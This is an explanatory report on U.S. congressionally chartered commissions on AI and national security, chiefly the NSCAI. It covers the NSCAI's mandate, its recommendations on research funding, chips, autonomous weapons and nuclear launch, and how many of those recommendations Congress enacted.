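# Congressionally chartered commissions on AI and national security

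## What a congressionally chartered commission is and what it can do

The United States Congress sometimes passes a law creating a commission to study a policy problem that its own members and staff do not know well. The commission is a panel, mostly of outside experts and former officials, with a staff, some money and a deadline for reporting back. It can recommend laws but cannot make them. Congress has chartered commissions on terrorism, Medicare, airline competition, military base closures and, since 2018, artificial intelligence.

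Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. The commission worked until October 2021 and concluded that the United States was not prepared for the AI era. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has advised Congress since 2000 on trade and security ties with China, and its work now includes AI. Its latest yearly report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18, 2026 and has a chapter on China's effort to control AI technology from chips to models. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (Solarium) dealt with cyber attacks rather than AI, but it is the obvious comparison to the NSCAI because the same 2018 act created both.

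Nobody has an exact count of these commissions because no law defines them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) lists 174 that were created by law between 1989 and 2025, but says it probably misses some because legislators put them in very long bills. It counts a body as a commission if Congress established it, it is temporary, it advises or commemorates (some commissions only plan anniversaries), members of Congress appoint at least some of its members, and it reports to Congress. The catalog includes the NSCAI and the Solarium but not the USCC, presumably because the USCC has no end date. It does include the USCC's short-lived predecessor, the Trade Deficit Review Commission. The USCC otherwise fits the definition, and "chartered commission" is a convenient name for both temporary and standing bodies.

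### From statute to report

Congress creates a commission through a few pages of statute that set out what it must study, who picks its members, how it is funded, when its report is due and when it dissolves. Legislators have wide latitude in setting these terms. The Congressional Research Service found deadlines ranging from under six months to more than three years, and costs from several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million. Most commissioners receive only their travel expenses.

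The wording of a commission's mandate influences what it recommends. Congress told the NSCAI to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported at the time. The commission was also told to consider military risk, ethics and international law. But its main task was to work out how the United States could advance AI for defense, so it was unlikely to recommend slowing AI development.

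Appointment rules also matter because they can let one party's appointees adopt a report alone. Democrats named six members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash, and Republicans named four. The commission adopted its final report on party lines, with all six Democratic appointees voting for it, according to Just Security. The USCC's charter guards against this by having four congressional leaders, two from each party, appoint three members each, and by giving each member one vote.

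Once the members are in place, the chairs hire an executive director, who hires everyone else. Mark Montgomery, who ran the Solarium's staff, complained that many commissions spend 12 to 18 months on this step, which he said should take two. His remark appears in *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo on the Solarium's methods from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that houses the Solarium's successor project. The memo is therefore a friendly insider's account, but it is useful on procedure. The NSCAI's timetable slipped as well. Davis Wright Tremaine described a six-month deadline, but the commission issued interim reports and published its final report in March 2021, about two and a half years after the act became law.

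To research the subject, commissioners then hold hearings, and staff interview officials, companies and academics. A commission may also have a right to government information. The USCC, for example, can take testimony under oath and obtain the information it needs directly from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other agencies, subject to rules that protect intelligence sources. Staff then draft findings and recommendations from this material, which the commissioners debate and vote on.

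Disagreements among commissioners rarely show in the finished report. The Solarium's members wanted a unanimous report. Samantha Ravich, one of the commissioners, told FDD that when members could not agree, they weighed whether a divisive proposal was worth including if it meant printing minority views that critics could exploit. A unanimous report is therefore good evidence of what all the members could accept, but it reveals little about what else they considered.

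Some commissions also draft legislation. Solarium staff turned 54 of the commission's 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of legislative text, ready for a senator or representative to introduce. This saves congressional offices the drafting work and forces the commission to decide which agency must do what, and by when, instead of just urging the government to "strengthen coordination."

The report then goes to Congress, and usually to the President as well. In most cases legislators have no duty to act on it or even to answer it. Congress can give a commission's recommendations more force, as it did for military base closures. Members agreed that the country had too many bases, but each wanted to save the one at home, so five times between 1988 and 2005 Congress empowered a commission to draw up a list of closures. According to the Congressional Research Service, once the President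 approved the list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the entire list. Congress gave the NSCAI, the USCC and the Solarium no such power, so they had to rely on persuasion, which historical research suggests works best after a crisis.

A commission can work on one problem full time, and it can handle a subject that falls between the jurisdictions of several committees, as AI does. A bipartisan panel may also give legislators political cover for an unpopular step. Critics say it lets legislators get credit for tackling a controversy while they put off taking a position on it. If that was the motive, the commission has served its sponsors' purpose even if Congress ignores its report, and a low rate of enactment is weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

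### Presidential commissions, committees and task forces

Washington has many similar bodies, and their names don't reliably show which ones are congressional commissions. The Congressional Research Service includes the Congressional Task Force on Economic Growth in Puerto Rico in its catalog of commissions but leaves out regulatory commissions, which have administrative power over an area of policy.

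The President creates a presidential commission, which typically reports to the President or to an agency head. For example, a 2016 executive order set up the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity inside the Department of Commerce, with up to 12 members, all chosen by the President (Federal Register, 2016). The Solarium Commission took up much the same subject two years later, but it reported to Congress, and congressional leaders chose its outside experts.

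Congressional committees consist entirely of sitting legislators, and unlike commissions, they can advance bills. Members of the House or Senate Armed Services Committee debate a draft, vote on amendments and send the result to the full chamber. A task force of members is a less formal group of legislators who study a topic together inside Congress. It needs no statute, and like a commission, it must rely on a committee to turn its ideas into a bill.

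The Solarium deliberately included members from both Congress and the executive branch. Four of its 14 members were sitting legislators, one from each party in each chamber, and four came from the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020). The legislators could therefore help write a recommendation as commissioners and later vote on it as members of Congress.

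| | NSCAI | USCC | Solarium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, section 1051 | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, section 1238 | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, section 1652 |
| Years | 2018 to October 2021 | October 2000 to the present | 2018 to December 2021 |
| Members | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Who appoints them | Administration officials and committee leaders in both chambers | Party leaders in the House and Senate, three members each | Congressional leaders; federal agencies for the four executive seats |
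| Sitting legislators | None | None | Four |
| Type of report | Interim reports, then a final report in March 2021 | Yearly report, due by December 1, in classified and unclassified form | Main report in March 2020, then shorter papers |

### The defense bill as a vehicle

All three founding laws in the table are versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the Defense Department and related programs each year. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year for which Congress enacted one. Most bills fail, so legislators who have a proposal that might not pass alone try to attach it to the NDAA, even if it falls under a committee other than Armed Services. The fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the act.

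Congress created the NSCAI this way. A stand-alone House bill to create the commission dates from March 20, 2018, according to the tracking site Bill Sponsor, and the Senate had a version too, but Congress passed neither by itself. Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats, was mainly responsible for putting the commission into the NDAA, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. President Trump signed that act on August 13, less than five months after the House bill appeared. Seven of the nine commissions that the Congressional Research Service lists for 2021 and 2022 also came from defense authorization acts.

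A commission's advice can also become law through the annual defense authorization bill. A second *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, on the bill's yearly process, describes several stages at which provisions can be added. The Defense Department submits legislative proposals. Subcommittee chairs and then the full committee chairs put forward drafts, which committee members amend. On the floor, the House has sometimes allowed hundreds of amendments, and the Senate has considered more than a hundred. Negotiators from the two chambers then settle on one text, which neither chamber can amend. A commission with a supporter at any of these stages has a chance of getting its recommendations into the bill, and if it fails it can try again the next year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), for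 instance, compares two versions of the fiscal 2027 bill and notes that, as of mid-October 2026, the House had passed one and the Senate committee had approved the other.

Congressional staff, for their part, need material for a bill as large as the NDAA. Montgomery told FDD that when the pandemic disrupted ordinary lobbying in 2020, "people who were looking to fill their NDAA trough had our stuff."

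But some recommendations are easier to pass through the NDAA than others. If an amendment falls partly under another House committee's jurisdiction, the Armed Services Committee typically wants a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. A recommendation about Pentagon hiring needs no such letter, but one about immigration or university funding probably does, and a chair who dislikes it can refuse to sign. A commission that depends on the NDAA should therefore have more success with its military proposals than with its civilian ones, whatever their merits.

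The NDAA also doesn't provide money. An authorization permits a program or sets its policy, while an appropriation, in a separate bill, lets an agency draw funds from the Treasury. For fiscal 2027, for example, the Senate's authorization bill contains the 3.6 percent military pay raise, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes the spending bill that would pay for it. So even if a commission gets a new program into the NDAA, the program may start small, late or not at all.

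The armed services committees often use the reports they publish alongside their bills to direct an official to do something by a certain date. These directions are not part of the enacted law and have no legal force, but according to the Congressional Research Service, agencies generally treat them as orders. A count of enacted sections will therefore miss them.

### Access to a commission's records

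How a commission reached its advice can matter as much as the advice, especially when its members have business interests in the subject. Two laws give the public a way to learn about that process.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The agency releases records under the act only when someone requests them, and it may withhold material that the act exempts.

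The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires the advisory bodies it covers to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their papers available for inspection. Congress decides which commissions FACA covers, and it exempted the USCC until 2005.

Whether these laws applied to the NSCAI became a matter for the courts.

### What the evidence has to settle

Readers can check whether a commission's advice became law by comparing its report with the statutes, but matches vary in degree. Congress may enact a proposal in full, enact part of it, or only order an agency to study the idea. A tally that counts these equally overstates how much of the commission's advice became law.

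It is much harder to tell whether the same provision would have become law without the commission, and arrangements that make a commission effective, such as seating members of Congress on it, add to the difficulty. Senator Angus King, who co-chaired the Solarium, sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Representative Jim Langevin, another of its members, chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee. Both could have written cyber provisions into the NDAA without a commission. Almost anything in the bill could also have come from the Defense Department, which submits its own package of requests each year. Matching text shows that a commission and Congress wanted the same thing, but showing that the commission caused the provision requires more evidence, such as a record of who drafted the language or a comparison with similar proposals that had no commission behind them.

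A commission could have changed how legislators think about AI even if Congress enacted none of its recommendations. For example, it could have led members to treat AI policy mainly as a race that the United States must win against China. Hearings and bills show what legislators said and when, but they are weaker evidence of where the language came from, since generals, executives and think tanks were talking about China and AI in the same years.

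## What the National Security Commission on AI recommended

Congress asked the NSCAI for at least three reports. The commission produced six between July 2019 and March 2021, along with a series of papers on COVID-19, and attached draft bill text and funding tables to several of the reports. The final report called for nondefense spending on AI research to reach $16 billion in fiscal 2025. The government spent about $3.3 billion that year, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

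### Mandate, members and timetable

Section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA gave the commission a broad mandate. The NSCAI's *Preface* to its final report lists national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological lead, investment in research, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future evolution of AI. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* notes that the act also supplied five definitions of artificial intelligence. Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, reports that it set aside $10 million in fiscal 2019 funds for the work.

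Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The other 13 members included academics, former officials, and executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, Inside Defense reported. Critics later questioned the executives' business interests. Senator Mark Warner nominated Senator Martin Heinrich, then withdrew the nomination and appointed Chris Darby, who ran an investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies, which left the commission without a sitting legislator.

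Federal agencies lent the commission civilian and military staff, according to the NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*. Some of the staff who worked on its advice to the Pentagon were therefore probably Pentagon employees. This is another reason not to assume that every idea in the commission's reports originated with the commission.

The members began work in the spring of 2019, after the deadline for their first report had passed. C4ISRNET reported that the commission was supposed to finish by October 2020, but it closed on October 1, 2021. *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (Leishman, 2021) reported the planned closure shortly beforehand.

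The commission divided its work into "lines of effort," which by early 2020 covered research, military applications, the workforce, hardware, cooperation with allies, ethics and foreign threats. Commissioners specialized in particular areas. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the chair introduced Mignon Clyburn as a member of the workforce and ethics groups and José-Marie Griffiths as head of the workforce group. The commission sent its recommendations on foreign threats to Congress and the executive branch in a classified annex, so the public record of its recommendations is incomplete.

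### Quarterly batches for the defense bill

In its interim report of November 2019, the commission set out seven principles and 27 preliminary judgments. These were mostly statements of direction, such as that global leadership in AI is a national security priority. By March 2020, the commission had decided to issue specific recommendations every quarter instead of holding them for the final report.

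The NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains that if the commission had waited until March 2021 to recommend anything, it would have missed the whole fiscal 2021 budget cycle. The President had just sent Congress his budget request, and legislators were starting on the authorization and appropriation bills. *US urged to double national security AI spending* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) counts 43 recommendations in this first batch, to which the commission attached a funding table and legislative language.

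The commission's main recommendation was to immediately double funding for nondefense AI research to $2 billion, from the $973 million the administration had requested for fiscal 2020. It argued that federal money had not kept up with the field's growth. Over five years, federal funding for computer science had grown by 12.7 percent, while the number of tenure-track university positions had grown by 118 percent. Agencies were turning down more grant proposals as a result, and academics were increasingly leaving for industry.

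The commission also matched its requests to the way Congress budgets. Its defense proposals generally had to fit within the existing defense total, so the money would have to come from other military programs. Its civilian proposals needed new money. Other requests cost little, and Congress could write them into the NDAA. For example, the commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up a joint steering committee on emerging technology, and the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, to report directly to the Secretary of Defense.

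In the second batch, the commission proposed a reserve corps of civilian technologists and a national academy to train digital specialists for government. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* reports that the commission then urged legislators to keep the steering committee and extra resources for university research in the final version of the bill.

The NSCAI's third batch, the *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), came out in October with 66 recommendations and about 20 pages of bill text. The recommendations varied widely in scale. One was a request to appropriators for $10 million to help more of the Air Force learn to code, and others would have reorganized how the intelligence agencies choose technology. The number of recommendations is therefore a poor measure of how ambitious or successful the commission was.

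By March 2021, Congress had adopted a number of the commission's proposals in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, according to the commission itself.

### The final report

The commission approved its final report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The roughly 750-page report has 16 chapters, which cover defense against AI-related threats and then economic and technological competition, mainly with China. Nearly every chapter has a "blueprint" of steps for particular agencies, and the appendices include draft legislation. The commission planned to spend its remaining months promoting the report while the new Biden administration prepared its first budget.

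The NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* describes the recommendations as interlocking and says the government must adopt them together. Congress rarely adopts a commission's recommendations all at once. If the commission was right, enacting half of them might achieve much less than half the benefit. But any commission has an interest in presenting its proposals as a package.

The commission recommended the largest sums for research and computer chips. The figures below come from the report's executive summary, Peterson's *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (2021), and Federal Budget IQ (2021), which sorted the report's funding appendix by agency.

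| Proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nondefense AI research | $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026 |
| Pentagon AI research | $8 billion a year by 2025 |
| National Technology Foundation, a new agency | $20 billion a year by fiscal 2026 |
| Domestic chip manufacturing | "Perhaps $35 billion" |
| Information technology for intelligence agencies | $1 billion in fiscal 2022 and $9 billion in later years |

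These amounts overlap, because the new foundation would have spent part of the nondefense research money. The $32 billion comes from doubling spending every year. Working backwards gives $2 billion for fiscal 2022, the same level the commission had requested a year earlier for fiscal 2021. The first step was therefore modest, and almost all of the growth would have come in the last two or three years, after at least one more congressional election.

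How much $8 billion would increase Pentagon spending depends on what counts as AI. Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) gives existing research spending as about $1.5 billion, which makes $8 billion a fivefold increase. But in a March 2020 memo, the commission put the Pentagon's fiscal 2021 request at $800 million for AI development plus $1.7 billion for AI-enabled autonomy, and said that this left out significant research by the military services. If both amounts are counted, the increase is closer to threefold.

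The commission was asking for far more than Congress had just approved. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, called for a little over $1 billion across three civilian agencies for the year, Peterson reported. Schmidt and Work expected the government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years. The commission called $40 billion a "modest down payment," according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

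Academic researchers often lack the computing power and data that large companies have, so the commission proposed spending some of the research money on a shared national infrastructure of cloud computing, test beds and open training data. It also recommended tripling the number of national AI research institutes.

**Semiconductors.** The commission warned that the United States relied almost entirely on foreign manufacturers for its most advanced chips, including those that run AI for defense. It recommended subsidizing several domestic sources of these chips and set a goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China. Because subsidies alone would not stop China from catching up, it also recommended working with allies to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

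The commission called the shortage of digital experts the greatest obstacle to AI readiness in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Besides the academy and the civilian reserve, it proposed a Digital Corps, modeled on the Army Medical Corps, so that technologists already in government could have careers as specialists. For the wider economy, it proposed a second National Defense Education Act with thousands of fellowships. To bring in more skilled immigrants, it proposed measures including new visas, twice as many employment-based green cards, and a green card for anyone who earns a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university. These immigration measures were poorly suited to the NDAA.

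The commission recommended a White House Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the Vice President, to write and oversee one strategy, because AI policy involves defense, trade, research and immigration, and no single department is responsible for all of them. Peterson compares the proposed council to the National Security Council.

The commission gave the Defense Department until 2025, about four years, to become "AI-ready." Its *AI and Warfare* chapter defines this as a force whose members have basic digital literacy and the software and infrastructure to use AI throughout training and operations. To get there, the department would build shared digital infrastructure, change how it buys software and give up some older weapons unsuited to AI. The definition contains no threshold, and the commission left the department to set its own performance goals, so outsiders would have struggled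 to tell in 2025 whether it had met the target.

The commission recommended more research on making AI systems secure and reliable, better testing at the Defense Department, and a senior official for responsible AI in each major agency. It presented these measures largely as a condition for using AI more widely, arguing that if systems kept failing, commanders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. This argument was consistent with its mandate to advance AI, and it gave officials who cared little about safety a reason to pay for testing.

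### Autonomous weapons

The most disputed chapter concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The commission opposed a ban on them. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and critics of the weapons want an international agreement to restrict or ban them.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the NSCAI judged that autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war, if a human authorizes their use and the military has designed and tested them properly. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the commission thought AI could help with that. It cited a study that found misidentification accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan.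 The law also forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage, and the commission left that judgment to human commanders.

Under the commission's proposal, a person would authorize an attack on a target or group of targets, and the weapon could then carry out the remaining steps without approval for each one. A weapon operating for a long time in a changing city might have to stop for new authorization more often than one underwater or in space. The commission rejected a rule requiring approval at every step because commanders might respond by using cruder, unguided weapons that do more collateral damage.

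The commission trusted existing Pentagon procedures to keep American weapons within the law. Under a 2012 Defense Department directive, senior leaders must approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before the military fields it. The commission noted that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent.

It had several objections to a treaty:

- States had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, so a treaty might be unclear or might restrict weapons that the United States already had.
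- Nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside weapons, and few militaries would allow that.
- Russia and China would probably not keep their promises, so a ban would mainly constrain countries that obey international law.
- If some allies joined and the United States did not, their forces would find it harder to fight together.

The commission was open to narrower limits if countries could find a way to verify them. It recommended research on verification methods, such as having weapons keep authenticated records of their operation for inspectors to spot-check.

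Critics disputed the legal judgment more than the practical objections. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* notes that people in the human rights and arms control community warn against trusting fully autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war at all. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* criticizes the commission for discussing the risks of these weapons mainly as causes of escalation between states. The commission acknowledged that the weapons might fail or interact in unexpected ways, and that faster warfare leaves less time to calm a crisis. But the same unpredictability also threatens civilians, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also warns of poor reliability in unfamiliar environments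 and of weakening human oversight.

The commission's position on the law depends largely on whether anyone can test such a weapon "properly." The position is reasonable if tests can establish how the weapon will behave in a place it has never encountered. If they can't, a commander may authorize an attack without knowing what the weapon will do, and holding the commander accountable afterwards won't protect the people it hits. The chapter cites procedures but no test results. The commission also said in the same report that the Pentagon needed better ways to test AI, which is in tension with its confidence that existing procedures were good enough.

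The verification argument is stronger. A supporter of a ban has to explain either how inspectors would detect a violation or why a ban would be worth having without inspections.

### Nuclear launch

The commission recommended that the United States publicly declare that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same, even though nobody could verify such a promise. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* called this one of the commission's most dramatic recommendations, but the American declaration would only have affirmed existing policy, under which the President must give the order.

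The commission saw the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side takes a risky step because it fears the other will. A country might automate its nuclear launch system if it suspects its rivals have done so. Public pledges could reduce that suspicion, and with it the pressure to automate, even without inspections. The commission admitted that pledges might not sway leaders who automate for other reasons, such as distrust of the people who would carry out a launch order. It also cited reports that Russia had once installed an automated "dead hand" system, and said Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been hesitant to make an equivalent pledge.

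The nuclear pledge is hard to reconcile with the commission's dismissal of Russian and Chinese promises on other autonomous weapons. The best defense is probably that the pledge would require no change from the United States, which already left launch decisions to humans, whereas a weapons ban would mean giving up capabilities it wanted. The pledge also covered only the decision to launch. The commission thought AI should still help with early warning and checking for false alarms.

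To reduce the danger of accidental escalation, the commission proposed talks with Russia and China about AI and military crises. These might eventually produce an agreement like the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, but for autonomous systems. The commission also recommended common standards with allies and research on ways to stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming autonomous weapons.

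### Privacy and civil liberties

The commission was less willing to take firm positions on the government's use of AI at home. Its chapter *Upholding Democratic Values* described how an agency could combine scattered data, much of it held by private companies, into a detailed picture of someone's life. The commission worried that officials might be unable to explain a system's recommendation, that a system could change after its initial tests, and that biased results could harm some groups more than others. It also said that facial recognition and similar tools might be developing faster than the rules for police use.

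The commission wanted intelligence, border and law enforcement agencies to remain able to use AI, but its recommendations would have made them disclose more about their systems and test them repeatedly for privacy and fairness. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* (2021) describes proposals for risk and impact assessments, audits and ways for people to seek redress when a government AI system harms them. Redress matters because, as the commission conceded, any system agencies deploy will sometimes be wrong.

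The commission proposed that Congress or the President create a task force to address many of the harder questions. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, its agenda included deciding when agencies must assess a system's risks, setting minimum requirements for biometric technology and deciding who should provide independent oversight. The task force would then recommend legislation.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had successfully sued the commission over its secrecy, objected to this. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* welcomed some of the protections but criticized the absence of binding limits on government AI. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, likewise told Nextgov in *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021) that the commission had deferred the question of legal limits to the task force.

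CAIDP's *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI* had criticized an earlier 263-page draft more harshly, saying that it mentioned privacy, fairness and transparency often but made no specific recommendations to put them into practice. The final report did better because it recommended audits, disclosure and redress, which an agency can be required to provide. But it named no use of AI that the government should give up, and an agency could have followed all its advice on civil liberties while continuing to expand facial recognition.

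## How many of the NSCAI's recommendations became law

The best-supported figure is 19 recommendations in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, the first defense act Congress wrote after the commission began making specific proposals. The commission had made about 80 by then, so roughly a quarter became law, some in a weaker form. For later laws, published accounts give only vague counts such as "several" and "many."

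### The published counts

The commission was vague about how many of its recommendations became law until shortly before it closed in 2021. In September 2020, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) told a House subcommittee in *Joint Written Testimony* that the two pending versions of the fiscal 2021 defense act reflected "several" of the commission's more than 80 recommendations. In its final report, the commission claimed "a number of" them. It later gave a figure of "over 19" for the fiscal 2021 act, as Leishman reported, and added that Congress was considering others for the next defense act and for civilian science bills.

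"Over 19" is an odd way to count separate items. Perhaps the staff had 19 clear matches and a few doubtful ones. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an AI newsletter article, puts the number at 19, a figure it got from Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson. Her examples include testing military recruits for computational thinking, training personnel offices to hire AI specialists, and funding civilian AI research. Both versions of the number come from the commission, which had an obvious reason to count generously.

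Outside experts were no more precise. In *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), published by the Washington defense think tank CNAS, one staff member found "several" NSCAI recommendations in the FY2022 act and another found "many."

### "Over 190 laws"

The Batch, citing an article in *Wired*, reported that the commission's recommendations went into over 190 laws in 2021 alone. This figure can't be right if "laws" means acts of Congress.

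Fewer than 150 laws on all subjects were enacted in 2021, and The Batch's article appeared before the year was over. Congress numbers its public laws in order. The fiscal 2022 NDAA, which President Biden signed on December 27, 2021, was Public Law 117-81, the 81st law of the Congress that convened that January. The previous Congress added about 60 more in the first days of the year, starting with the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* lists as Public Law 116-283.

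The figure of "over 190" laws may come from counting provisions, or bills that never passed, as laws. It may also be a typo for "over 19", since the same article has both numbers. Either way, the claim is too unreliable to repeat.

### What Congress enacted

The table below shows whether Congress enacted each of the main recommendations in full, in part or only as a study or plan, across five years of legislation. For the fiscal 2021 act, it relies mostly on *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), a section-by-section guide from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

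| Commission's proposal | What Congress enacted | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the Joint AI Center reports to the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, section 232: director reports to the deputy secretary | Full |
| Steering committee on emerging technology, led jointly by Pentagon and intelligence officials | Section 236: the Secretary may create one, made up of Pentagon officials, to last until October 2024 | Partial |
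| New Pentagon guidance giving leaders and technical experts more control over hiring | Section 1751: the Pentagon reviews its guidance and revises it if needed | Partial |
| Four national security agencies or groups of agencies assess whether they have the expertise to buy AI responsibly | Section 235: the Pentagon alone does so | Study only |
| Shared national computing resource for AI researchers | Section 5106: a task force to plan one | Study only |
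| $2 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal 2021 | National AI Initiative Act: a little over $1 billion for three agencies in the first year | Partial |
| Subsidies for domestic chip factories | Authorized in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, funded in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Full |
| Specialist careers for digital experts in government | Fiscal 2022 NDAA: digital career fields and a digital talent recruiting officer at the Pentagon | Partial |
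| Common practices for responsible AI | Fiscal 2023 NDAA: the White House budget office must consider the commission's paper on the subject when it writes guidance for agencies | Partial |
| Public declaration that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons | Fiscal 2025 NDAA: a policy that AI should not compromise human action in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions | Partial |

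Some of these labels are debatable. The "study only" label for section 235 may understate how closely Congress followed the commission, which had itself asked for a study. Congress granted that request for the Pentagon but left out the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The research funding is hard to grade because the commission's $2 billion covered all civilian agencies, while the act set amounts for only three.

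How to classify the recommendation on nuclear launch depends on how much weight a policy statement deserves. The executive branch had already made much the same commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. A count of statutes would miss this, even though a public government statement is closer to what the commission asked for than a clause in a defense bill.

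The commission worked hard on the fiscal 2022 act, which came after its final report. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said the commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. CNAS listed new investments in AI and a pilot program for buying military technology faster among the results. CNAS fellow Megan Lamberth had hoped for stronger measures on recruitment and research infrastructure.

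Not all of the enacted provisions have lasted. The Pentagon merged the Joint AI Center into a new Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022. In August 2025 it put that office under the under secretary for research and engineering, so the Pentagon's main AI office no longer had the direct reporting line to the deputy secretary that the commission had secured for the Joint AI Center. The steering committee's authority expired in October 2024.

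Congress has since required a similar body. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, to prepare the department for advanced AI, including AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most cognitive tasks. Its chairs are the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two of the three officials the NSCAI wanted in charge of its committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the new committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. At the end of June, they found no public sign of whether the Pentagon had set it up. The committee's report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

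The 2026 act resembles the commission's advice in other ways. The NSCAI had wanted better testing of military AI, and section 1533 orders a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive on autonomous weapons, which the commission had trusted to keep American weapons within the law. These provisions address problems the commission had raised, but that alone doesn't show that they came from its recommendations.

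### The Joint AI Center, from recommendation to law

The change in the Joint AI Center's reporting line is a good case to follow closely because every stage left a document.

1. In March 2020, the commission recommended that the center's director report directly to the Secretary of Defense, who could delegate the job to the deputy secretary. The director then reported through the department's chief information officer. The NSCAI argued that AI projects would get more support from the military services if a top official was responsible for them. It suggested that the Secretary issue a memo immediately and that Congress put the change into the fiscal 2021 NDAA.

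2. The commission attached two short paragraphs of bill text. Under these, the Secretary would "exercise authority and direction" over the center and could delegate that power no lower than the deputy. A note described the text as the staff's best effort and left the final drafting to Congress.

3. A House Armed Services subcommittee produced its own version within about a month. In the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities' *H.R. 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*, pages stamped April 29, 2020 contain a section 215 that gives "authority and direction" over the center to the deputy secretary and has the director report to him. But the section is far longer than the commission's draft. It also covers buying AI and access to data, and it lets the deputy hand administrative duties back to the chief information officer.

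4. By July it was section 217 of the House bill, as the Congressional Record (2020) shows. In September, Schmidt and colleagues endorsed that section at a hearing before the same subcommittee.

5. In the final act it became section 232, under which the director reports to the deputy secretary. FedScoop's *Nearing passage, the NDAA is full of AI and cyber policy changes* noted that the bill also gave the center authority to buy technology.

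Congress enacted this recommendation in full, since the commission had been willing to accept the deputy. But the recommendation accounts for only part of section 232. The House evidently had its own plans for the center, because its subcommittee also wanted a board of directors, which the commission had not proposed in its March memo. The final act contains a board of advisors.

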